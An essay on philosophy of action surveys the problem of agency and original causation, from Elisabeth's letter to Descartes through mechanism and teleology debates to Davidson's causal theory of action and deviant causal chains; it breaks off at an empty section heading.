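# Agency, Original Causation and the Mind-Body Problem

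## Two questions about mind and body

The mind-body problem is the question of how thoughts, feelings and decisions relate to the physical body. Since the late twentieth century, philosophers have mostly discussed it as a problem about experience. The brain is made of matter, and it is hard to see why anything that happens in matter should feel like something. But people also lift cups and sign contracts, and they ordinarily take themselves to be the source of these events, not just the place where they occur. If a person consists entirely of matter, and earlier physical conditions make matter move as it does, it is not obvious what is left for the person to do. It is disputed whether this is a real question, separate from the one about experience, and the dispute extends to animals, single cells and machines.

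### Elisabeth's letter

The question about action is the older of the two in modern philosophy. In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to René Descartes about his *Meditations*, which argued that a human being is a union of two substances, a soul that thinks and takes up no space, and a body that takes up space and does not think. She asked how the soul, if it is only a thinking substance, can affect the "bodily spirits" to bring about voluntary actions. Physiologists of the time supposed that these spirits were a fine matter that ran through the nerves and worked the muscles. Elisabeth's letter opens the modernised English text of *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), which dates it 6 May. The French text in *Correspondance avec Elisabeth* (2010) dates it 16 May, a difference that matches the ten days between the old and new calendars.

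She argued that how a thing moves depends on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the surface texture and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and a surface with a shape requires extension, that is, taking up space. Descartes's soul has no extension and, as far as she could see, cannot touch anything. She therefore asked him for a fuller definition of the soul that said what it is as well as what it does.

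Descartes replied that we go wrong when we picture the soul moving the body as one body moves another. He compared the soul to weight, which people used to think of as a real quality, distinct from the stone, that carries it toward the centre of the earth. They found this easy to grasp without imagining that the weight pushed the stone by touching its surface. Descartes considered the idea false of weight, but he suggested that we have it for conceiving how the soul moves the body. Elisabeth did not see why a mistaken theory of weight should teach her anything about the soul, and she said that she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to grant that an immaterial thing could move a body. In his next letter Descartes conceded that the mind cannot clearly conceive at the same time that soul and body are two things and that they are one. He told her that ordinary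 life and conversation teach us their union better than philosophy does.

Most commentators think Elisabeth was attacking dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are two substances, but Katarina Peixoto disagrees in *What did Elisabeth ask Descartes?*. Reading the correspondence in light of a 1648 letter on moral conscience, she argues that Elisabeth's concern was practical from the start, and that Descartes's first reply turned the exchange toward metaphysics. Elisabeth's question partly supports this reading, since it ends with voluntary actions. Her argument about contact and extension is harder to reconcile with it, because it appears in the same first letter and bears directly on whether an unextended soul could move anything. On either reading, Elisabeth began by asking about action rather than why people feel.

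Her question remains even if we give up the soul. Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, points out that few philosophers now believe in immaterial souls, and that the difficulty arises again within physicalism, the view that everything is fundamentally physical. If every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause, then the movement of an arm has one too, somewhere in the nerves and muscles, and a decision or a wish seems to play no part in causing it.

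### How experience became the central problem

Tim Crane traces how the emphasis shifted in *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in the 20th Century*. Early in the century, philosophers as different as G. E. Moore and Edmund Husserl treated consciousness as the mark of everything mental, including thought, and puzzled over how it gives us access to a world outside the mind. From the 1920s to the 1950s, behaviourists restricted psychology to measurable behaviour. Edward Tolman, a leading behaviourist, used the term "raw feels" in 1932 for whatever such a science could not study. Behaviourism declined, but on Crane's account it left behind a picture of the mind in which most mental life does not essentially involve consciousness, which is treated as a residue.

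Later theories also had trouble with that residue. Functionalism, the dominant view of the 1970s and 1980s, defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury produces and that makes a creature wince and withdraw. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that two creatures might be alike in all these causes and effects even if one had different experiences from the other, or none. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that there is something it is like to be a bat, and that we could not learn what it is like from any amount of objective knowledge about bats. According to Crane, by the end of the century "the problem of consciousness" had come to mean the problem of how any physical thing could be conscious.

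David Chalmers (1995) gave this form of the problem its best-known statement in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He separated the "easy" problems of explaining what a mind can do from the "hard" problem of explaining why experience, also called phenomenal consciousness, accompanies these abilities. He argued that finding the mechanism that performs an ability fully explains it. Similarly, someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asks how it comes to be a gene has made a conceptual mistake, because storing and transmitting that information is all there is to being a gene. But he argued that the question of why there is experience stays open even after every mechanism is known.

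Chalmers lists "the deliberate control of behavior" among the easy problems. He thought getting the details right might take a century or two, but he saw no difficulty in principle. If he is right, Elisabeth's question about voluntary action is now a question for neuroscience, and the mind-body problem proper concerns only experience.

His own test shows where one could disagree with him. Suppose a neuroscientist has traced every step from a decision to the contraction of a muscle, and a listener says, "You have explained how the arm went up under the brain's control, but not how the person raised it." If raising an arm is just the arm going up under the right kind of control, the listener is as confused as the one who asked about the gene. But if an action also requires an agent, and no description of controlled movement accounts for one, then the complaint is fair and action has its own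 hard problem.

Kim asked both how there can be consciousness in a physical world and how the mind can exert causal powers in one. Philosophers call the second question the problem of mental causation. He thought more was at stake in it than in the old debates about free will and scepticism, because perception, memory, reasoning and every voluntary movement involve mental causes or effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, if minds had no influence on behaviour, nobody would do or mean anything, although bodies would still move and mouths would still make sounds.

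Mental causation is not quite the same topic as agency. Jennifer Hornsby (2015), in *Causality and "the mental"*, observes that Descartes and Elisabeth wrote about a soul and a body, whereas the recent debate concerns events. That debate began with Donald Davidson's 1970 principle that at least some mental events interact causally with physical events. Someone could accept this principle and still wonder what part the person plays in these events. There are also possible agents to which few people would attribute beliefs or decisions. Helen Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, similarly concludes that the puzzle about free will is one case of a wider and prior puzzle about how anything manages to act and not merely respond as inanimate things do. Her cat, with wet food in one bowl and dry food in another, seems to settle which it will eat, although philosophers have usually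 treated free will as a puzzle about human beings and moral responsibility.

### Doing and happening

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. Whenever I raise my arm, it goes up, but it can also go up without my raising it, as when a friend lifts it while I sleep or a spasm jerks it. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, which might be an intention, an effort of will, or a special kind of cause. They also disagree about whether raising an arm is the arm's going up with something added. It may not be, just as a genuine banknote is not a forgery with an extra ingredient.

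An agent is a thing that can act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the term "agent" can be used so broadly that it covers anything that affects anything else, including acid that corrodes metal, but many philosophers restrict it to beings capable of intentional action. The broad usage leaves no problem to solve, while the narrow one excludes most living things by definition.

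Three examples resemble familiar human action to different degrees. A person at a meeting raises an arm to vote. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, toward water with more sugar. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a new, largely random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on balance it moves up the gradient. A robot that a security firm built to guard a door rolls into the doorway when its camera detects a face that is not on the owner's list.

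Each case has a counterpart in which something merely happens. Hong Yu Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) contrasts raising a hand in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and a deliberate kick with the jerk of a knee under a doctor's hammer. The contrast applies to thinking too, since a person can reason a problem through or have the solution simply occur to them. A current can carry the bacterium along, and someone can shove the robot or a short circuit can spin its wheels. We can therefore distinguish normal working from interference or breakdown in all three cases, but this does not show that all three act, since we can draw the same distinction for a washing machine. Wong makes this point about artificial systems: we can distinguish a learned output from one caused by a glitch without having shown that the system is active, in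 any substantial sense, when it produces the learned one.

For this reason Wong separates two questions that philosophers of action have tended to treat as one. The "problem of action" is to say when a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency and when it merely happens to the system. The "problem of agenthood" is to say whether the system can act at all. The problem of agenthood comes first, because if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour can be an exercise of agency. Philosophers could neglect this problem while they wrote about healthy adults, since hardly anyone doubts that healthy adults are agents, but they cannot neglect it when they write about infants, insects and robots. Wong admits that the problem of agenthood also depends partly on the problem of action, since nobody can decide whether a bacterium is an agent without some idea of what an action by a bacterium would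 be. He proposes to approach agenthood through a system's inner architecture and its behaviour.

### Being the source

People expect an agent's action to start with the agent, which requires more than movement from within. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of causation involved. Event causation is the causation of one event or state by another, as when a spark causes a fire. Agent causation is the causation of an event by an agent as such, where this does not reduce to causation by events or states in the agent. The grammar of a sentence does not show which kind it describes. "The boulder flattened the barn" has the boulder as its subject, yet most philosophers would accept restating it as "the boulder's rolling downhill caused the barn's collapse." Hornsby resists such restatements even for ordinary objects. Those who believe in agent causation need to resist them only for agents.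 On their view, when a person raises an arm, even a complete list of the events in the person's brain does not include everything that caused the arm to rise.

Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Steward illustrates it with a piece of potassium dropped into water, which skids across the surface and catches fire. We readily believe that its size and shape, the temperature of the water and a few other conditions settle its exact path, and that the potassium itself settles nothing. We are less ready to believe this of a cat. Nor do we have to think, given current physics, that the whole world is like the potassium, because the moment when a radioactive atom decays appears to be random. But randomness gives no one control, and an atom does not act merely because its decay has no determining cause.

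Original causation, which means being the source of an effect, has two readings. On the strict reading, a thing is the source of an effect only if no earlier cause settled that the effect would occur. If determinism is true, nothing is a source in this sense. On the looser reading, a thing is the source of an effect if its own organisation controls the effect, however that organisation arose. The bacterium is plausibly a source in the looser sense, since its own chemistry regulates its tumbling. The robot's circuits regulate its wheels too, but a firm designed them for its own purposes. Many people would therefore say that the robot's agency is derived, meaning that what looks like its agency really belongs to its designer or operator. Philosophers disagree over whether the looser sense is enough in the case of the person with the raised arm, and whether anything could satisfy the strict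 one.

Philosophers have taken four main positions. On the standard view, action needs only the right mental causes, so I raise my arm when my beliefs, desires and intentions make it go up in the right way. Others hold that agents are basic causes, meaning that the person, rather than an event in the person, causes the action. A third group draws on biology and finds the source of action in a kind of organisation specific to living things, found in bacteria but not in robots. The fourth position rejects Elisabeth's assumption, made when she contrasted the soul with things that push, that physical causation is easier to understand. On this view, we understand how one stone moves another no better than we understand how a decision moves an arm.

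## The argument that mechanism treats living things as made things

Some critics of modern biology think that biologists treat living things like the guard robot, whose agency seems to belong to the firm that built it. Biologists explain an organism much as an engineer explains a machine, and a machine owes its purposes and its motion to the people who make it and set it going. But biologists do not believe that anybody made organisms. According to these critics, biologists therefore cannot say where an organism's purposes come from or treat the organism as the source of what it does. The argument depends on a contrast between living and made things that goes back to Aristotle.

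### Aristotle's bed

In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature from things that exist through other causes, such as craft. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature, because each has within itself a source of motion and rest. Motion here includes growth and alteration as well as change of place. A bed, insofar as it is a bed, has no such source. It falls when dropped, but only because it is made of wood.

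Antiphon remarked that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. He took this to show that a thing's real nature is its material. Aristotle drew a different conclusion about living things. Human beings come from other human beings, so a living thing passes on its form as well as its material, whereas a carpenter has to give each new bed its form. Aristotle's distinction between natural and made things is not the same as the distinction between living and lifeless things. In his physics even a stone falls because of a tendency of its own, so an inner source of motion is not enough to make something an agent.

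Aristotle also held that natural things have purposes although nobody plans them. Swallows build nests, and plants send their roots down for nourishment, without deliberating. He wrote that craft does not deliberate either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. On this view, a ship and an oak both have purposes, but the ship's came from people. Philosophers now say that an artifact, a thing an agent makes on purpose, has extrinsic purposiveness because its maker or user sets its ends. An organism has intrinsic purposiveness if the ends it serves are its own.

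### The animal as God's machine

Nearly two thousand years later Descartes, in *Discourse on the method*, tried to explain the living body without giving it any purposes of its own. His main example was the heart. He thought that blood drips into its chambers, where the heart's warmth makes the drops expand, and that this expansion forces some valves shut and others open. The heart actually pumps by contracting, but the form of his explanation mattered more than the details. He argued that the heart's motion follows from the arrangement of its parts, its heat and the nature of the blood as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. Most of what the body does, he thought, could come about in the same way. He wrote that nobody who knew the moving figures that craftsmen built would find it strange to regard the body as "a machine made by the hands of God".

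According to Descartes, we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape. We could recognize a machine in human shape, because it could not arrange words to answer whatever was said to it, and because it would fail at some tasks however well it did others. He argued that reason can be used on any occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. Some animals do certain things better than we do, but he thought this showed only that "it is nature which acts in them according to the disposition of their organs". He compared them to a clock, which measures time better than a person can. On this view, an ape does not act as a person does, because its movements come entirely from the way God arranged its parts.

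Other writers used the comparison for theological purposes. Steven Shapin, a historian of science, explains in the London Review of Books that Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton described matter as inactive and used the image of a machine to show how completely nature depends on God. The same image supports the argument from design, which William Paley put in its best-known form in *Natural Theology* (1802). Someone who finds a watch on the ground and sees how its parts work together will infer that a watchmaker made it. The eye of a fly is more intricate than any watch, and no human made it, so by the same reasoning it had a far more intelligent maker. If the argument is right, the eye is for seeing just as the watch is for telling the time, and each purpose belongs first to the maker.

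Boyle and Newton did not manage to treat matter as wholly passive. Shapin points out that Newton stated his first law of motion in terms of an "innate force of matter" by which a body stays in its present state. Neither man was sure that machinery alone could explain life.

### Leibniz's restless clock

A century before Paley, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz rejected the passive picture without giving up mechanism. According to George Scialabba's *The Difference It Makes* (2016), Leibniz thought that the closed mechanical systems of Boyle and Newton could not explain motion or change, so he posited an active force underlying all material events. He named it *vis viva*, living force, and measured it by multiplying a body's mass by the square of its speed. He wrote that everything in nature happens mechanically, but that the principles of mechanism are metaphysical.

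Leibniz's clocks were therefore livelier than Paley's watch. The German word for a clock's balance, the part that swings to and fro, is *Unruhe*, which also means disquiet, and Leibniz used it as a model of our bodies, which are never perfectly at ease. He also asked readers to imagine a thinking machine as large as a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz inferred that perception belongs to the substance of things and not to the operation of their machinery.

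Physicists kept the quantity Leibniz had defined, which is now halved and called kinetic energy, but they did not need to suppose that a moving cannonball was in any way alive. Also, if every piece of matter is active, activity cannot explain why a cat seems to settle where it goes while a lump of potassium skidding over water does not.

### Riskin's history of the ban on agency

In *The Restless Clock* (2016), the historian Jessica Riskin argues that the theology of design left science with a lasting rule against attributing will or agency to natural phenomena. Under this rule, a physicist may not say that a clock's weight falls because it wants to be nearer the centre of the earth, and a botanist may not say that plants pursue sunlight. In a draft of the book's introduction, *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man* (2015), she maintains that purely passive machinery was never believable by itself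 as an account of living nature, and that people could believe in it because they had "outsourced" perception, will and purposeful action to a divine engineer.

In Riskin's account, those who wanted a science without God put agency back into nature, because passive machinery needed an engineer. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who wrote *Man a Machine*, described a living body as an organised machine whose parts were themselves active. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, an early theorist of evolution, held that organisms develop new capacities in response to new challenges and pass them on. Riskin regards such organisms as machines that make and transform themselves, and she traces the idea back to Leibniz.

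She argues that Darwin inherited both traditions and never reconciled them. He accepted the theologians' idea that an organism's parts are fitted to their uses, but rejected the designer. He also accepted their opponents' idea that living forms transform themselves, but would not attribute agency to those forms because scientific explanations were not supposed to include it. She thinks this is why evolutionary biologists still argue about purpose. She adds in Stanford News' *Stanford historian examines age-old inquiry about what it means to be 'living'* that atheists such as Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett do not seem to realise that their picture of passive organisms began as part of an argument for God.

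Critics have doubted several parts of this history. Riskin argues that matter and spirit mingled in the Catholic Middle Ages and that Protestantism separated them. In her first chapter, she cites the Rood of Grace at Boxley Abbey in Kent, a fifteenth-century mechanical Christ that rolled its eyes, frowned and smiled at pilgrims, as evidence that "mechanical" did not yet mean passive. Shapin thinks she exaggerates how common such figures were, and notes that radical Protestant sects in England believed that all matter was full of spirit. Scialabba objects that medieval theologians distinguished body from soul as sharply as anyone, whatever ordinary worshippers may have felt about the statues.

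The importance of clockwork is also uncertain. The machines that most impressed Descartes ran on water, and some of them responded when a visitor approached. Flowing fluids were a better model than toothed wheels for a body in which spirits were thought to run through the nerves. People could also imagine nature running by itself without having seen a clock. *De Mundo*, a Greek treatise once attributed to Aristotle, predates the mechanical clock by more than a thousand years, and it compares God's government of the world to a device that performs many different movements after its operator releases a single catch. These doubts weaken Riskin's explanation of why the passive view spread when it did. They matter less for her claim that the design argument supported that view, since a maker can be inferred from a pump as readily as from a clock.

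Even if Riskin's history is entirely right, it cannot show that the ban on agency is mistaken, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion while looking for a divine harmony in the heavens. Riskin herself says that she questions biologists' convictions as a historian, not as a biologist. Her history can still weaken the defence that no serious science of life ever did without the ban, since a biologist who argues this has to account for Lamarck. A biologist friend told Riskin that phenomena seem less purposeful the more we learn about them, but when she pressed him, he admitted that this was a matter of faith. His first answer was better, because if explanations that do not mention purposes keep succeeding, that is evidence in their favour, whoever first thought of them.

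### The argument in steps

Without the history, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine's purposes and its first motion come from whoever makes or uses it.
2. Mechanistic science treats organisms as machines.
3. On the mechanistic view, therefore, an organism's purposes and first motion come from a maker or user.
4. Science recognises no maker or user of organisms.
5. On the mechanistic view, therefore, an organism has no purposes and originates nothing.

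Two opposite responses to the conclusion both assume that each step of the argument is correct. A mechanist may accept the conclusion and say that purposes and agency are illusions. A critic of mechanism will reply that organisms plainly do have purposes, so mechanism must be false or incomplete.

The claim about first motion is doubtful even for machines. Somebody has to wind a watch, but a river turns a mill wheel once the miller opens the gate. Animals also get their energy from outside, as food, so if relying on outside energy disqualified a thing from originating its own movements, no animal would qualify. What directs the energy seems to matter more. In a clock, the mechanism does this by letting the weight fall one tooth of a wheel at a time. The clockmaker set up that arrangement but may have died long before the clock strikes. So on the looser reading of original causation, which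 requires only that a thing's own organisation control the effect, the clock is arguably the source of its striking.

The claim about purposes is stronger. A watch tells the time because people want to know the time, and if its owner starts using it as a paperweight, it acquires a new use even though its parts have not changed. Animals seem different. A farmer who keeps a cow for milk has given her a use, but the cow still eats and avoids danger for her own sake. The critic of mechanism relies on this difference and argues that mechanistic biologists cannot acknowledge it.

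Whether mechanism treats living things as made things depends on what it means to treat an organism as a machine. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a thing by its parts, their arrangement and the physical laws they obey, without appeal to purposes. Geologists explain a volcano's eruption this way, by the pressure of gas dissolved in magma, without implying that anyone made the volcano. An organism can therefore have a mechanistic explanation without being an artifact. The argument needs the stronger claim that biologists regard organisms as artifacts. Auguste Nahas observes in *Organisms as Agents* (2025) that the word "machine" has no fixed meaning that would settle whether they do. People have had clocks, steam engines and computers in mind at different times.

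Descartes did not think that mechanism required a maker at every point. In the *Discourse* he imagines God creating a chaos of matter, giving it laws and leaving it to form stars, planets, seas and plants. He writes that he wanted to explain animals and the human body in the same way, but did not yet know enough to show how nature must produce them. He therefore supposed that God had formed the human body complete. In that passage, at least, the maker stands in for an explanation that Descartes lacked and that later scientists might hope to supply.

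### Purposes without a maker

According to Darwin's theory of natural selection, organisms vary, offspring resemble their parents, and variants that survive and reproduce better leave more descendants. Over many generations, parts come to fit their uses without a designer. Aristotle had considered a loosely similar idea from Empedocles, who suggested that parts of animals came together by chance, and that well-organised combinations survived while others, such as oxen with human faces, died out. Aristotle answered that teeth grow in the right way always or nearly always, and that chance does not produce such regularity. This was a fair objection to Empedocles, who did not explain how a lucky combination would repeat itself. It does not work against Darwin, because inheritance explains the regularity.

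The obvious reply to the argument from mechanism is that organisms have purposes, which evolution gave them. But this reply may be incomplete. Nahas distinguishes the question of how intricate order could arise at all from the question of why some of the resulting things pursue goals. Darwin is widely held to have answered the first. Natural selection explains how a well-made eye, which Paley's designer might have produced, could arise without a designer. It does not follow that an animal with such eyes is the source of anything it does.

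Twentieth-century scientists again looked to machines to try to answer the question about goals. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology*, which became the founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They proposed that goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from a target and adjusts to reduce the difference. A homing torpedo and a cat chasing a mouse both do this. The three men knew that torpedoes and cats differ in material and structure, but thought this irrelevant because they were comparing only how each behaves in relation to its surroundings.

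Biologists adapted the idea. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for goal-directedness that biologists could study without embarrassment, and in 1974 Ernst Mayr defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to a program. In organisms this was the genetic program, which natural selection had written and every cell followed. Mayr declared the problem of purpose solved. Nahas classes both cybernetics and teleonomy as "artifact models" of purpose, because scientists using them tried to explain the purposes of organisms by likening organisms to designed things, while Aristotle and later Kant had found a difference between the two. He considers both models failures because a goal has to be somebody's goal, and we cannot identify whose goal it is from a feedback loop.

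Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, had made a similar objection in a 1953 essay on cybernetics, later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished having a purpose from serving one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew who fire it, and feedback helps it do so. If it turned round and sank their own ship, it would have failed only by their standards. A cat has purposes of its own, because it must eat to go on existing. Jonas pointed out that a feedback machine still exists when at rest, whereas an organism that stops working to maintain itself soon ceases to exist.

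This seems to me the best argument that artifact models leave something out, but it is less clearly an argument against mechanism.

If a cat's purposes are its own because its activity keeps it alive, then they depend on how its parts and processes are arranged, and a mechanistic biologist can study that arrangement. Jonas believed that such purposes also involve a felt concern for one's own existence, which no outside observer could measure. If he is right, agency depends on experience, and the two questions about mind and body are no longer separate.

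### Whether anything is missing

Critics of mechanism assume that a complete account of an organism's parts would omit its agency. Thomas Henry Huxley ridiculed a similar assumption about life in *On the Physical Basis of Life*, his lecture in Edinburgh on 8 November 1868. He noted that an electric spark turns a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen into water, whose properties are nothing like those of the two gases, yet nobody supposes that something called "aquosity" entered the water and took charge of it. Huxley asked why "vitality" should explain living matter any better.

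Riskin opens her book with this joke and argues that it is funny only to people who already accept the ban on agency and think that active powers have no place in science. That may be true of the audience, but Huxley also argued that we do not need an extra ingredient every time a whole has properties that its parts lack. This counts against the view that agency is something added to a body, but not against the view that certain bodies can act because of how they are organised, just as water can be wet without an added ingredient.

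Scialabba sides with Huxley and goes further, saying he cannot see how a world with agency would differ from one without it. Riskin defines agency as an intrinsic capacity to act in a way that is neither predetermined nor random. The word "intrinsic" is meant to separate a squirrel from a rock, but Scialabba replies that squirrels, like everything else, act only when other things act on them. Without that word, agency is a capacity to act that we can detect only when something acts, which explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. He borrows William James's phrase for free will and calls agency a fifth wheel to the coach.

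Part of this argument is hasty. We first learn that sugar is soluble by watching it dissolve, but chemists can say which properties of sugar make it soluble and predict that a lump nobody has wetted will dissolve. A capacity to act might likewise have a basis that we could find in a squirrel but not in a rock. The same shove moves a rock in much the same way every time, while its effect on a squirrel depends on whether the squirrel is hungry, frightened or asleep.

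Scialabba could accept all this and still ask what the word "agency" adds to a description of the squirrel's nerves and hormones. Someone who holds the looser view of original causation can answer that it adds nothing, because the squirrel's agency consists in that kind of internal control. Riskin's own definition makes this answer harder to give, since it requires that an agent's actions not be predetermined, and internal control alone does not guarantee that. Those who believe that an agent causes things over and above the events inside it cannot give this answer at all, and they still have to explain the difference to Scialabba.

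## The view that action needs only the right mental causes

Most contemporary philosophers of mind and action accept some form of the causal theory of action. Its supporters would agree with Scialabba that agency is not an extra ingredient. On this theory, an action is something that an agent's own mental states cause in the right way, and an agent is anything whose mental states can do this. We would still have to explain how a physical thing can believe or want anything, but after that there would be no further puzzle about how it can act.

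### Acting for a reason

Davidson proposed the theory in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", when many philosophers denied that reasons could cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Under Wittgenstein's influence, they held that a reason explains an action by showing its point. For example, learning that a driver is signalling explains why his arm is sticking out of the window, apparently without citing a cause.

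"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens Davidson's collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), in which he also corrects parts of the paper. He argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing fancies. A person can have one without thinking the action worth doing, as a man might with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action, and claims that they cause it.

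Suppose a woman at a meeting raises her arm. She wants the motion to pass and believes that raising her arm will help. She also wants to stretch her stiff shoulder and believes that raising her arm would do that too. If she raised her arm only to vote, then she had a reason to stretch but did not act on it. Both reasons fit the movement, so fit alone cannot explain the difference between them. Davidson's answer is that she raised her arm *because* she wanted the motion to pass, and that "because" has the same causal meaning here as in "the window broke because a rock hit it."

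Davidson's opponents need another account of the "because" that connects an action to its reason. Carl Ginet has suggested that an intention accompanying the action can make this connection without causing anything, so that a person votes if she intends, by that very movement, to vote. But people can be wrong about their own motives. In one of Davidson's examples, a man who is poisoning Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. It is hard to see what his mistake would be if neither motive made him do anything.

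The theory also answers Wittgenstein's question about what remains when we subtract the arm's going up from the raising of it. Nothing else need happen at the same time, because the raising is the arm's going up, if it has the right causes, just as an injury is a burn if heat caused it. The same movement would not be an action if a spasm caused it, and an injury that looks like a burn is not one if frost caused it.

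People also do things by accident, and the theory has to count some of these as actions. In another of his examples, Davidson flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He does one thing, which we can describe in several ways. It is intentional when described as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler, and it counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one description. A knee jerk caused by a doctor's hammer is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description.

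Davidson answered several objections to the claim that reasons are causes. One is that the woman may have wanted the motion to pass for months, so her desire alone cannot explain why her arm rises now. Davidson replied that a plate may be cracked for months before a knock breaks it. Hearing the chair call for a show of hands is the woman's equivalent of the knock. Another objection is that causes require laws, and we know no strict laws that connect reasons with actions. Davidson replied that we need not know the law, or even have the right words for it. If one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports a catastrophe on page 13 the next day, the hurricane may have caused the catastrophe, but nobody should look for a law about events reported on page 5.

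A. I. Melden objected that if desires cause our behaviour, we are helpless victims of what happens in us. Davidson thought this worry came from assuming that every cause has an agent. On that assumption, either I cause whatever causes my action, which leads to an endless regress, or something else causes it and I seem to be its victim. He answered that "some causes have no agents", and that our own reasons are among them. This gives original causation on the looser reading. The woman is the source of her vote because her own beliefs and desires control it, whatever caused her to have them. Critics who think the agent has disappeared from this picture want more than that.

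### The climber

Davidson himself raised the theory's most persistent difficulty. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. They gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused him to loosen it, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

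Some deviant chains go wrong only after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which may rule out this case because the man planned to kill his enemy with a bullet. The proposal does not help with the climber, because the chain goes wrong before he has done anything, and the plan does not describe how a desire should move a hand.

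Requiring an intention as well as a desire does not help either. Suppose the climber decides to let go in a minute, and this decision makes his hands shake. His intention causes his hands to loosen, but he still does not let go intentionally. Some philosophers therefore require the intention to cause the movement directly, without anything like nervousness in between. But signals in nerves and muscles always come between an intention and the movement it causes. To say which intermediate events are acceptable, we would already need to know the right way for an intention to cause a movement.

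A more promising repair requires the movement to be sensitive to exactly what the agent intends to do. When the woman intends to raise her right arm halfway, it goes halfway, and if she had meant to raise the left one, the left one would have gone up. By contrast, if the climber had thought of letting go with one hand, or of lowering his companion gently, he might have been just as unnerved and lost his grip in the same way. Bill Brewer observes that the climber's belief and desire cause the fall, but the fact that they provide a reason for letting go is causally irrelevant.

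This seems to identify what is wrong with the climber, but it is harder to say how much sensitivity an action needs. A paralysed patient who can move only one eyelid may blink intentionally, although he has almost no other movements to choose from. Agency can also be doubtful when there is plenty of sensitivity, as in an imagined case where a patient's arm nerves no longer work. A surgeon reads the patient's intentions from a brain scan, decides each time to go along with them, and stimulates the muscles to match. The arm moves exactly as the patient intends, yet we may think the surgeon is moving it. If an automatic device replaces the surgeon, the patient seems to be moving the arm again, with an unusual prosthesis. A causal theorist can exclude chains that pass through another person's decisions, but sensitivity alone does not explain why those decisions should matter.

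### Guidance while the movement lasts

The climber also has no control over his hands once they start to slip. Harry Frankfurt made this kind of control central to his account of action in his 1978 essay "The Problem of Action". He thought the causal theory was wrong to distinguish an action from a mere movement by what came before it. He proposed that a person acts when her movements are under her guidance as they occur. She need not be correcting them all the time. A driver coasting downhill may like the car's speed and direction well enough to leave the controls alone, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to intervene. Aguilar (2021) emphasises that this criticism applies to the whole causal theory and not just its treatment of skilled control, since Frankfurt thought that being the agent of a movement simply is guiding it.

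Many causal theorists have accepted that guidance matters and tried to explain it causally. When someone reaches for a cup, the intention to grasp it persists during the reach, and the hand changes course if the cup moves. No intention guides the climber's grip in this way as it loosens, so if the rope caught on one of his fingers, nothing in him would be working to free it.

Guidance by an intention seems to me the best available account of what the climber lacks, but it does not cover everything. A single keystroke may be over before the typist could correct it, so the theory must rely on sensitivity or on a readiness to correct that has no time to operate. Some bodily processes also correct themselves without our guidance, as our pupils do when the light fades. The causal theorist can say that we do not guide our pupils because no intention controls them. Frankfurt would have found this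 too narrow. He pointed out that a spider walking differs from a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings, and he thought that we find the same contrast in our own case. If so, either spiders have something like intentions or the contrast does not depend on intentions.

Alvin Goldman thought it was up to scientists to discover the right kind of causal route. *On deviant causal chains* defends the view that the theory needs no general criterion. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, sides with Davidson, who despaired of spelling out the right kind of route, and argues that the problem affects any theory that defines action by its mental causes. It also affects causal theories of other mental phenomena. For instance, we see a tree only if the tree causes our experience by the right kind of route. Most of us would not conclude from this that seeing has nothing to do with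 causes.

Davidson similarly continued to believe that reasons cause actions but gave up hope of a complete definition of action. This position is reasonable if we only want to know whether reasons are causes, but less satisfactory if we want to know whether agency is anything more than causation by mental states. If we can recognise the right causal routes only by asking whether the person was in control, we have used the idea of an agent to explain what an agent is.

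### The agent's own part

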